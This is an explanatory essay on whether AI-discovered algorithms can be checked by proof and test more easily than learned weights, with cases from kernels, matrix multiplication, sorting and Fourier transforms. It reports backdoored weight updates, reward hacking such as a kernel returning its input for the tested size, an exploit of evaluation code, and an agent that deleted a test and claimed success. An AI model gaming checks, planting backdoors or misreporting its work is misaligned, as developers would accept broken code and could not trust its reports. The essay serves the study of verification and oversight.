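# Can machine-discovered algorithms be verified more easily than learned weights?

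## Two ways an AI system can improve itself, and what checking them means

An AI system consists of a neural network and the ordinary software that trains and runs it. The network's computation depends on its learned weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the network's outputs score well. The software includes GPU kernels, low-level programs that run on many threads of a graphics processor at once; the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients (measures of how each weight affects the error) into weight updates; and the harness, the code that gives a language model prompts, tools and memory. AI systems now write a good deal of this software. An AI can therefore improve a system, including its own, through further training, which changes the weights, or by writing a better program.

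Someone has to accept or reject each improvement. Some AI safety researchers think programs are much safer to accept than learned weights, because people can read programs and computers can check proofs about them. How true this is depends on what the program does and what counts as a check.

### Two candidates on one day

A developer might have to decide whether to accept two candidates, meaning improvements proposed by an AI. One is a GPU kernel of about 300 lines that a language model wrote to multiply two matrices. It is the running example in *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for proving kernels correct. The developer already has a reference implementation, a simple, trusted program for the same job, written in the neural-network library PyTorch. So the question about the kernel is narrow, namely whether it returns the same product as the reference for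 every pair of matrices.

Inside the kernel, groups of 32 threads copy a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the two slabs, and then overwrite them with the next pair. The faulty version that Zhang and colleagues discuss is missing a barrier, a line that would make the threads wait for one another. Without it, one thread can overwrite a slab while another is still reading it. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes. The kernel can still pass every test, because on a given GPU the reads may always finish in time, even though the language's definition doesn't guarantee that order.

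Besides honest mistakes like that one, a kernel can contain errors that benefit its producer. If a model is rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests, it may learn to write code that passes those tests and does little else. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an audit of machine-written kernels that had already passed the tests of the system that produced them. Of these, 39.5% were broken in ways that no rounding tolerance would make acceptable. A malicious producer could also plant a wrong answer for one rare input.

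The other candidate is a weight update. The developer has asked a contractor to finetune a small code-writing model, or train it further on new examples, and now has the new weights and a few sentences describing what the training should change. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studies this decision. The developer wants to know whether the update has any security-relevant effect that the description doesn't cover. Finetuning can accidentally damage an unrelated skill. It can also install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger phrase is in the prompt. In Bulut's main case, the backdoored model writes code that sends its web requests to the wrong host. The contractor may have planted the backdoor, or a stranger may have poisoned the contractor's training data. A test reveals the backdoor only if the test prompt contains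 the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

Weights can be partly inspected. Bulut wrote a script that condenses the difference between the old and new weights into one page of affected words, then gave the page to a language model. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 updates that carried the same backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices. It caught 46 of the 47 backdoored updates when the page instead came from running the updated network on six example tasks. The network had 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and no attacker was trying to evade the method. These tests give the developer a detection rate for one kind of backdoor, while stronger assurance is available for the kernel.

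### Tests, proofs and what they rest on

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. For the kernel one can write it in a line. Let *D* be the set of allowed inputs, *S* the reference implementation and *K* the kernel:

for every *x* in *D*, *K*(*x*) = *S*(*x*).

A test compares the two sides for some values of *x*. Two 16-by-16 matrices of 16-bit numbers allow 2^8192 different inputs, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A proof is based on the text of the program and covers every *x* at once, just as a school proof about even numbers covers all even numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter statement than the line above. It requires that, from any starting state of memory that holds the input in the agreed place, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the right answer in the agreed place. If the barrier is missing, their proof fails, and the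 failure identifies two threads that access the same memory cell.

People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), where a small core program called the proof checker accepts or rejects each step. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong program, given its assumptions. It is complete if it accepts every right program in its class. Neither property is enough alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Someone guarding against bad candidates will insist on soundness and tolerate some incompleteness. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, for example, a rejection does not imply that the kernel is wrong.

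The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for its conclusion to be true of the running system. Zhang and colleagues have to trust that their mathematical model of the GPU matches the hardware. They also prove equality only over exact numbers and rely on tests to check the effects of rounding on a real GPU. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) identifies machine-written kernels with errors that escape both conventional tests and proofs over exact numbers.

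The specification belongs to the trusted base too. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) states in Lean what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. This mistake does little harm, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A different mistake could produce a true statement about the wrong thing, with a valid proof.

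### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. This seems to rule out verifying machine-discovered algorithms. To see why Turing's result holds, suppose such a decider *H* existed. One could then write a program *G* that runs *H* on *G*'s own text and does the opposite, looping forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stopping if it outputs "loops". *H* would be wrong about *G*, so *H* cannot exist.

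Rice's theorem extends this from halting to behaviour in general. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), which proves the theorem in Rocq, states it as "no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable". A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written, and a non-trivial one holds for some programs and fails for others. For example, a method that could tell whether any given program squares its input could also solve the halting problem. To learn whether program *A* halts, one could write a program that first runs *A* and then returns the square of its own input. That program computes squares exactly when *A* halts. The same argument applies to the property "agrees with the reference implementation", so no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

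The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about this kernel. Work on the fifth Busy Beaver value shows how much can be proved without such a method. That value, 47,176,870, is the largest number of steps a five-state Turing machine (a very simple mathematical model of a computer) can take before halting when it starts on an empty tape. To establish it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) needed to know whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. No program can decide this for all machines, so they wrote a series of programs that each decide it for a large family of machines, and proved in Coq that these programs were correct. They wrote individual proofs for the thirteen machines that none of the programs could decide.

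Particular cases can still be very hard. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with only 744 states that encodes the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Whether it halts was an open question until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does. A matrix multiplication with fixed loops is much easier to analyze than either machine.

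Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They show that no procedure can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs always satisfy a given judge. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary models, and that developers can still build systems from proven parts by steps that preserve the proven property. They also observe that a feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through a fixed number of layers, always halts. If its input has *L* bits, one could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs. Such weights are therefore hard to verify because of their size and the lack of a specification, not because of undecidability. Rice's theorem is a greater obstacle to verifying programs.

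Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself, so a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing. He grants, however, that a fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment. This matters a lot to a developer who decides on candidates one at a time, because the developer can require a proof for each and reject any candidate without one, though some good candidates will be rejected because nobody found a proof.

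### Trusting the output without trusting its author

Joar Skalse, a researcher in technical AI safety at King's College London, has made the general case for the program route. He starts from the difference between a mathematical proof and a chess move. Anyone can check a proof line by line without relying on the mathematician's honesty or skill. To accept a chess move as good, one must trust the player or play well oneself, and much of what people want from AI is like the chess move. One can check the output where that is possible, find grounds to trust the network, or find grounds to trust the training that produced it. Skalse adds a fourth option, which is to let the untrusted network write a program for the task, check the program, and run it in the network's place. For instance, a network might write a rule-based program that gives medical advice, and people might then establish that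 no input leads it to recommend homeopathy, which they could never establish for a chatbot by trying prompts.

Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposes a version that relies entirely on proof. A person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker validates the proof. Tegmark puts the checker at 300 lines of Python. He compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

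Alpöge's AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a large-scale example of the principle, and nobody had to judge the AI's motives to check it. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, used two independent tools to confirm that the library proved exactly that statement, and ran several proof checkers on the library. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

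They did have to trust the checkers, which is harder when a proof's author is capable of finding bugs in them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's proof checker and its rivals during 2026, and that people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof. He had seen no agent try this without being asked. His answer was a checker that itself comes with a proof of soundness, which was one of the checkers the communities ran on Alpöge's library.

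Skalse's proposal is conditional on the network not hiding a backdoor in the program that its checkers cannot detect. How hard this condition is to meet depends on how the program is checked. Someone reading the program could miss a backdoor, whereas a sound proof that the program meets its specification rules out any backdoor that would violate it. The network could then hide a backdoor only in behavior that the specification does not cover.

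### Reading, specifying and proving

"Programs are easier to verify" bundles together three claims, and each can be true where the others fail.

One is that programs are easier to read than learned weights. Skalse's proposal depends at least partly on this, whereas Tegmark expects both code and proof to be too long for anyone to read. A reader can also miss errors in a short program. The kernel has only about 300 lines, but a missing barrier is easy to overlook among so many similar lines.

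Writing a system as a program doesn't in itself make it easier to specify, because the difficulty depends on the task. The kernel is easier to specify than the weight update because a reference implementation already defines the kernel's correct output, while the weight update's only specification is a few sentences of English. No one has a formula for good medical advice, and writing the adviser as a program does not supply one. One might prove that the program never recommends homeopathy, but that is a small part of what a patient needs.

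The third claim is that programs are easier to prove things about once a specification exists. Their form does help, because a proof can follow a program's loops, functions and named variables one by one, whereas a network's weights have no comparable divisions. Even so, the question about the 744-state machine took 167 years to answer, although the machine is short and the question is exact.

The balance should therefore differ with the kind of program an AI writes. A kernel replaces a known computation with a faster one, so it has a specification from the start. For a new optimizer, one can prove that the code implements its formula, but the developer wants to know whether the formula trains better networks, which depends on weights that do not exist yet. Agent code contains a network. Melo and colleagues note that a language model with a fixed limit on its steps always halts, but the same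 model in an agent's loop may run forever. One might prove that a harness never executes a command without permission, whatever text the model returns. Such a proof would hold for any model, good or bad, so it could not show that the commands were wise.

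## Writing down what a discovered algorithm must do

A check on a program can only be as strong as the specification behind it. If developers can define the right output for every input, they may be able to prove that the program always returns it, but if they can only score the program on examples, they learn only how it did on those examples. AI systems have discovered programs of both kinds, and some in between.

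| What the developer can write down | Example | What a check can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact mathematical definition | Sorting a list | The right output for every input | Speed on a real machine |
| A reference implementation | A faster GPU kernel | Agreement with the reference on every input | Mistakes in the reference |
| A partial property | A compressor whose files decompress to the original | The property, for every input | Whether the program is any good |
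| Only a score | A rule for scheduling jobs | The score on the cases measured | Behaviour on all other cases |

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has produced candidates for several of these rows. It uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and an automatic evaluator to select which versions to keep. Its results include a new scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, which must equal the matrix product exactly, and a faster kernel for training Google's Gemini models, which must agree with the kernel it replaced. Another result is a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. No single assignment is correct, so Google could only measure the benefit, which was about 0.7% of its computing capacity on average. That average doesn't rule out a terrible decision on an unusual mix of jobs. New training rules can also be judged only by a score.

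Useless programs can easily satisfy partial properties. If *C* compresses a file and *D* decompresses it, the developer can require that *D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*. Two programs that return their input unchanged meet this requirement but save no space. A program that exits at once never crashes. The developer therefore also needs a score, such as the average size of the compressed files. Combining a proof with a score can still work well if the proof covers the most serious failures. In this example, the proof rules out losing a file's contents, whereas poor compression only wastes some disk space.

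### Matrix multiplication as a table of numbers

The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4×4 case to 49. The entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, which take far more computation to multiply than to add, so saving a multiplication is worthwhile even if it requires some extra additions.

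In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search for matrix multiplication schemes as a game, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications. The scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve later found one with 48 multiplications that works for ordinary and complex numbers.

All these schemes have the same form. Call the 16 entries of the first matrix *A*₁ to *A*₁₆, those of the second *B*₁ to *B*₁₆, and those of the answer *C*₁ to *C*₁₆. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of *A*s by a weighted sum of *B*s:

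*p*ᵣ = (Σₐ *u*ᵣ(*a*) *A*ₐ) × (Σ_b *v*ᵣ(*b*) *B*_b).

Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the products:

*C*_c = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ(*c*) *p*ᵣ.

The whole scheme consists of the coefficients *u*, *v* and *w*, of which there are 48 × 48 = 2,304. Multiplying out the brackets shows how much of *A*ₐ*B*_b ends up in *C*_c. The amount is

Σᵣ *u*ᵣ(*a*) *v*ᵣ(*b*) *w*ᵣ(*c*),

and it must be 1 if the definition of matrix multiplication puts that product in that entry, and 0 if not. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the right answer is 1 for 64 of them. The fixed array of ones and zeros is the matrix multiplication tensor.

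Strassen's 2×2 scheme is small enough to try by hand. Its top-left entry is *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇, where

- *p*₁ = (*A*₁₁ + *A*₂₂)(*B*₁₁ + *B*₂₂)
- *p*₄ = *A*₂₂(*B*₂₁ − *B*₁₁)
- *p*₅ = (*A*₁₁ + *A*₁₂)*B*₂₂
- *p*₇ = (*A*₁₂ − *A*₂₂)(*B*₂₁ + *B*₂₂)

The top-left entry should be *A*₁₁*B*₁₁ + *A*₁₂*B*₂₁, so *A*₁₁*B*₂₂ must not appear in it. That product occurs once in *p*₁ and once in *p*₅, and the minus sign in front of *p*₅ cancels it. A full check repeats this for all 64 combinations of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of the result.

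For AlphaEvolve's scheme, the check computes 4,096 sums of 48 terms each, or 196,608 terms in all. Each term is a product of three coefficients. The coefficients are built from whole and half numbers, so a computer can do the sums exactly, in well under a second. If all 4,096 sums are right, the scheme and the definition are the same formula and agree on every pair of matrices. If one sum is wrong, the scheme gives a wrong answer when *A*ₐ and *B*_b are 1 and all other entries are 0, so the check never rejects a correct scheme.

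The check also doesn't depend on how the coefficients were found. AlphaEvolve found them by evolving a numerical search program that gradually approached a solution and then rounded it. That process doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the check applies to the rounded numbers.

The specification must include the number system. AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme passes the check in arithmetic modulo 2 but fails for ordinary numbers, because some entries are off by a multiple of two. The exact check doesn't cover rounding errors on real hardware or the code that carries out the scheme.

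A table like this cannot show that a scheme is the best possible either, since that would require ruling out every better scheme. When the 48-product scheme is applied to larger matrices by repeatedly splitting them into blocks, the number of operations for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as about *n*^2.792, against *n*^2.807 for Strassen's. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such bounds, lists an exponent of 2.371177 as the record before October 2026, when OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this took a 111-page paper, which came with a partial machine-checked proof.

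### Sorting and the zero-one principle

Sorting also has an exact definition. The output must contain the same values as the input, in ascending order. Five 64-bit numbers have 2^320 possible inputs, but 32 tests are enough to verify one kind of sorting program.

A compare-and-swap network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the values in two given places and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. A network for five places can therefore be verified by testing it on all 2^5 = 32 lists of zeros and ones.

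Suppose a network fails on some list and leaves a 7 in front of a 3. If we replace every input value above 3 with 1 and all the others with 0, no two values reverse their order, so each step still puts the smaller one where it did before. If the two are now equal, it doesn't matter which goes where. The network therefore ends with a 1 where the 7 was, in front of a 0 where the 3 was. So any network that fails also fails on one of the 32 lists of 0s and 1s.

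The argument relies on the program being a network. A program that counts the ones in its input and writes that many ones at the end would pass all 32 tests, but it could not sort 3, 1, 2. A checker therefore has to establish the program's form before running the tests. One could also check the matrix scheme by running it on the 256 pairs of matrices that contain a single 1 each, but those tests amount to a proof only because the scheme consists of weighted sums and products in a known arrangement.

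AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, found short assembly routines for sorting three, four and five numbers by adding one processor instruction at a time. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions where the human benchmark had 18, and the one for five has 42 instead of 46. During the search, AlphaDev ran each program on test lists and rewarded it for putting values in the right place. Engineers later added the new routines to the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.

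The routines use conditional moves, so they are not strictly compare-and-swap networks. A conditional move copies a value only if an earlier comparison came out a certain way, and a careless sequence of these moves can duplicate one value and lose another. However, the argument for the zero-one principle also works for any circuit made of minimum and maximum operations, and AlphaDev's best-known saving uses only these operations. At one point in a sorting network, *B* is already no larger than *C*, and the code has to find the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C*. AlphaDev's version saves an instruction by taking the smaller of *A* and *B*, which gives the same result. If someone first shows that a whole routine computes minima and maxima in this way, 32 tests are enough to verify the five-number case.

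A checker can also skip that step and run more tests. A routine that only compares and copies values treats 3, 1, 2 just as it treats 30, 10, 20. Five values have 541 possible orderings, counting ties, so 541 tests cover every case. The tests need to include ties because a routine that copies a value only when one number is strictly greater than another can be right for all distinct numbers and wrong when two are equal.

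Exact definitions can also help with much larger programs. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, asked language-model agents to write the fastest possible program for a children's counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5. The agents produced 1,053 lines of assembly code. A single Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints, on any configuration of up to 64 threads. Once they had a proven version, the agents could keep rewriting the code for speed because the definition of the right output stayed the same. The speed was measured rather than proved. The slowest run reached 334 gigabytes per second, compared with a record of 224 for a human-written program.

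### Fourier transforms: right answers and operation counts

If the whole point of a discovery is that it takes fewer steps, the developer may want a proof of that too. The discrete Fourier transform is a good example. It turns *n* numbers, such as sound samples, into *n* others that show how strongly each frequency is present. With ζ = *e*^(2π*i*/*n*), the definition is

*y*ⱼ = Σₖ ζ^(*jk*) *x*ₖ, where *k* runs from 0 to *n* − 1.

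Computing the discrete Fourier transform of *n* numbers directly from its definition takes about *n*² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* operations. In *Fast Fourier Transformation*, Ballarin (2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that an implementation of the fast method always matches the definition, and that the inverse transform restores the original numbers up to a constant factor. Both results would also hold for the slow method, so they don't show that the implementation is fast.

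In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs on the order of *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) operations, with ε = 10⁻¹³. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) calls the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now". Even for a billion numbers, it would save only about three parts in ten trillion, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm came out in a release of hundreds of papers. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues. Lean code alone is not enough, since Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Lean proofs of improved versions of the Fourier transform result appeared within days. By 11 October, Big O Speedrun listed ε = 0.00102 as Lean-verified, a separate label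 from "claimed" and "human verified".

Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, used OpenAI's Codex to raise ε to 0.0030201659. Their Lean proof shows both that fixed programs compute exactly the transform defined above for every length *n* and that the total number of operations grows no faster than *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε).

The second part is meaningful only if the specification defines what counts as work. Yao and Liu use an idealised computer that handles exact complex numbers. A program may obtain one number of the same kind as ζ, and doing so counts as work, as does preparing any other constant, performing an arithmetic operation or accessing an array. Whole numbers and memory addresses must stay below a fixed power of *n*. Otherwise, a program might pack an entire array into one huge number and process it in a single step. Yao and Liu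 also ran a tool called Comparator to confirm that they had proved the reference statement of the problem rather than an easier variant.

Their bound still leaves out a constant factor, which could be enormous. The construction multiplies a building block by itself 11,640 times, and Yao and Liu note that this affects the constant. A developer transforming a real array would know that the answer is right in exact arithmetic, but not whether the algorithm would run any faster.

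On 24 November OpenAI determined how far such savings can go in linear circuits, another standard model. Each gate computes a weighted sum of two values already available, and the cost is the number of gates. The transform needs at least a constant times *n*√(log *n*) gates, and *n*(log *n*)^(1/2+ε) gates are enough for any ε above zero. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the Lean proof covers both bounds. It also covers correctness, because it defines the cost of a transform as the smallest number of gates that compute it exactly. The Lean proof does not cover a related result on multiplying polynomials.

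Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the proof on a home computer in about four hours. According to Maier, Ikesan found no unfinished steps or extra axioms, and the check failed, as it should, when Ikesan deliberately changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3. The rebuild required four small patches and used Lean's own proof checker rather than an independently written one.

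This theorem is less useful to a programmer than its precision might suggest. It concerns the number of gates in the best circuit for each length, not a program that anyone can run. The model doesn't count the work of preparing the constants or moving data, and moving data takes up most of the running time of real Fourier software. Maier calculates that for a million samples even a perfect implementation could gain a factor of only four or five, ignoring constant factors.

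### Requirements about the outside world

In all these examples, mathematics defines the correct output, but much of what people want from AI concerns its effects in the world. For example, a drone should not hurt anyone, and a DNA synthesizer should not help start an epidemic.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to such requirements. The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including the uncertainty in those effects. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. For a DNA synthesizer, the aim would be to prove that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

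Unlike the specification for a GPU kernel, this one includes a world model. The certificate covers what happens in that model, so it is only as reliable as the model is accurate.

Andrew Dickson thinks that no adequate model will exist for the threats that matter most, at least in the near term. He cites the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis computer and software errors made up only about a fifth of the risk.

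Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates of failure rates, as they do for bridges, but he objects to calling the results guarantees.

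Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits based on that theory, along with rules for building safely. He also argued that people can design systems to be provably safe. He expected AI to make this require much less work, and cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

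That forecast has held up very well, as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But Dickson's main complaint is that safety in the world, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, has no exact statement. An AI could also write the world model, but a proof checker could not check whether the model was accurate. People would have to compare it with measurements, which again yield estimates.

The appeal to physics is also weaker than it looks. Another participant in the debate pointed out that nobody derives how water freezes from quantum field theory alone. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, correct them by experiment, and build in large margins for whatever they miss. That works well for bridges because no one is searching for cases where the approximations fail, as a capable adversary might.

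Omohundro's point about design is stronger, especially since he said his main concern was protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. Programmers can define what it means for a server to keep its keys secret, and they can try to prove that it will do so whatever message an attacker sends. Proving that a program poses no threat to anything else is far harder. Its ordinary requests might trigger a bug in someone else's database, and no specification can list bugs that nobody has found.

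Some defenders of the approach therefore have narrower requirements in mind than Dickson does, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Given a fixed list of forbidden sequences, part of this requirement is that the control software must never start a job whose sequence contains an item on the list. This is a partial property, like the compressor's, and because it concerns only text, one can prove it without simulating cells. The proof would not cover someone who rewires the machine, and biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list.

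## Testing a candidate, and how candidates pass without doing the work

The easiest way to check a program against its specification is to test it. Search systems such as AlphaDev use tests to choose among candidates, and many developers accept machine-written code based on tests alone.

### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently at random. All *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they all pass, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After a thousand passes and no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and after a million, below about three in a million.

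A program that takes a single 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, so a million passing tests still allow about 13,000 failing inputs. If a malicious author had planted one wrong answer, the million tests would have a 0.02% chance of hitting it.

Accidental errors can also be very rare. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. In one version, a thread could read a value while another thread was overwriting it, and return a mix of old and new bytes. This happened about once in 225 million reads. If such failures are independent, a tester needs about 675 million reads for a 95% chance of seeing one. The tests caught the bug because they made up to 1.07 billion reads; a test with a million reads would almost certainly have missed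 it.

The 3/*n* rule also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. The failure rate on other inputs could be as high as 100%.

### A kernel that returned its input

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, contains 250 problems in which a language model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster GPU kernel that gives the same output. A hundred involve a single operation, a hundred a chain of operations, and fifty a whole network. In *KernelBench-Verified*, a study from Meta and Stanford, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading models on these problems and then checked the results more strictly.

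One of the problems is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The test input is a table of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checks whether its input has those dimensions and, if so, returns it unchanged, which is the right answer for numbers between 0 and 1. Because it skipped the computation, the program ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch, the highest speedup in the benchmark.

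That one test covers 1.6 billion numbers. By the 3/*n* rule, the program's failure rate on numbers between 0 and 1 is below about two in a billion, yet it gets every negative number wrong. Testing it on tables of other sizes wouldn't have revealed the error, because for those it runs a real ReLU kernel.

KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the tests, so GPT-5.5 could see what they looked like. Removing that code would also hide the table sizes, which kernel writers legitimately use. If a loop always runs 64 times, for example, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the processor's fastest memory. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore kept the sizes the same and added hidden tests with different values. Each kernel had to pass on four sets of inputs: the originals, the originals multiplied by 3, the originals multiplied by 0.01, and the originals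 with their signs reversed. The reversed signs exposed the ReLU program and most of the other failures.

The hidden tests also caught what look like honest mistakes. One kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is correct, but subtracting two nearly equal terms can lose most of the accurate digits. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

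### How much of the speedup was real

Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as the PyTorch code they were meant to replace. Under the stricter rules, they were only 0.88 times as fast, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty.

Most of this fall comes from a fairer baseline, not from catching wrong answers. Recent Nvidia chips contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices at once. PyTorch uses them for 32-bit numbers if the programmer sets one option, with little loss of accuracy. The original benchmark left the option off, so a kernel could look fast just by using the circuits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch as well. On the chained problems, this change cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests cut it only a little further, to 0.85. On single operations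 the hidden tests had more effect, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new baseline lowered it to 0.90.

The baseline alone affected 21.2% of problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%. The 11.6% includes every problem for which at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the original tests and failed a hidden one, so it isn't the share of kernels that cheated. Of the 29 problems in this group, 26 involve a single operation.

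The models can write fast kernels. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chained problems with a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default.

The study also dropped three problems whose correct output is always zero. One of them takes the largest number in each row and subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three problems and wrote programs that just return zeros, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. Those programs are correct for every input, so the fault was in the problems and no test should reject the programs.

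### Attacks on the test program

In the best-known earlier case, the system exploited a flaw in the test program itself. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, and claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups, and Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). In a number of cases this let it skip the correctness check, so testing those kernels on more varied inputs would not have helped. Sakana later published a benchmark with tougher conditions in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification,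 and Optimization*.

Training can encourage such tricks. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to write kernels by trial and error on 180 KernelBench problems, with a reward for good results. Instead of writing a kernel, the model sometimes copied the reference implementation, which guarantees the right output. Its developers had to add strict rules to stop this.

The problem also occurs outside kernels. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at the command line, and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. Agents also cheat in everyday work, though less often. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent failed to convert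 a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

### The database that recomputed its contents

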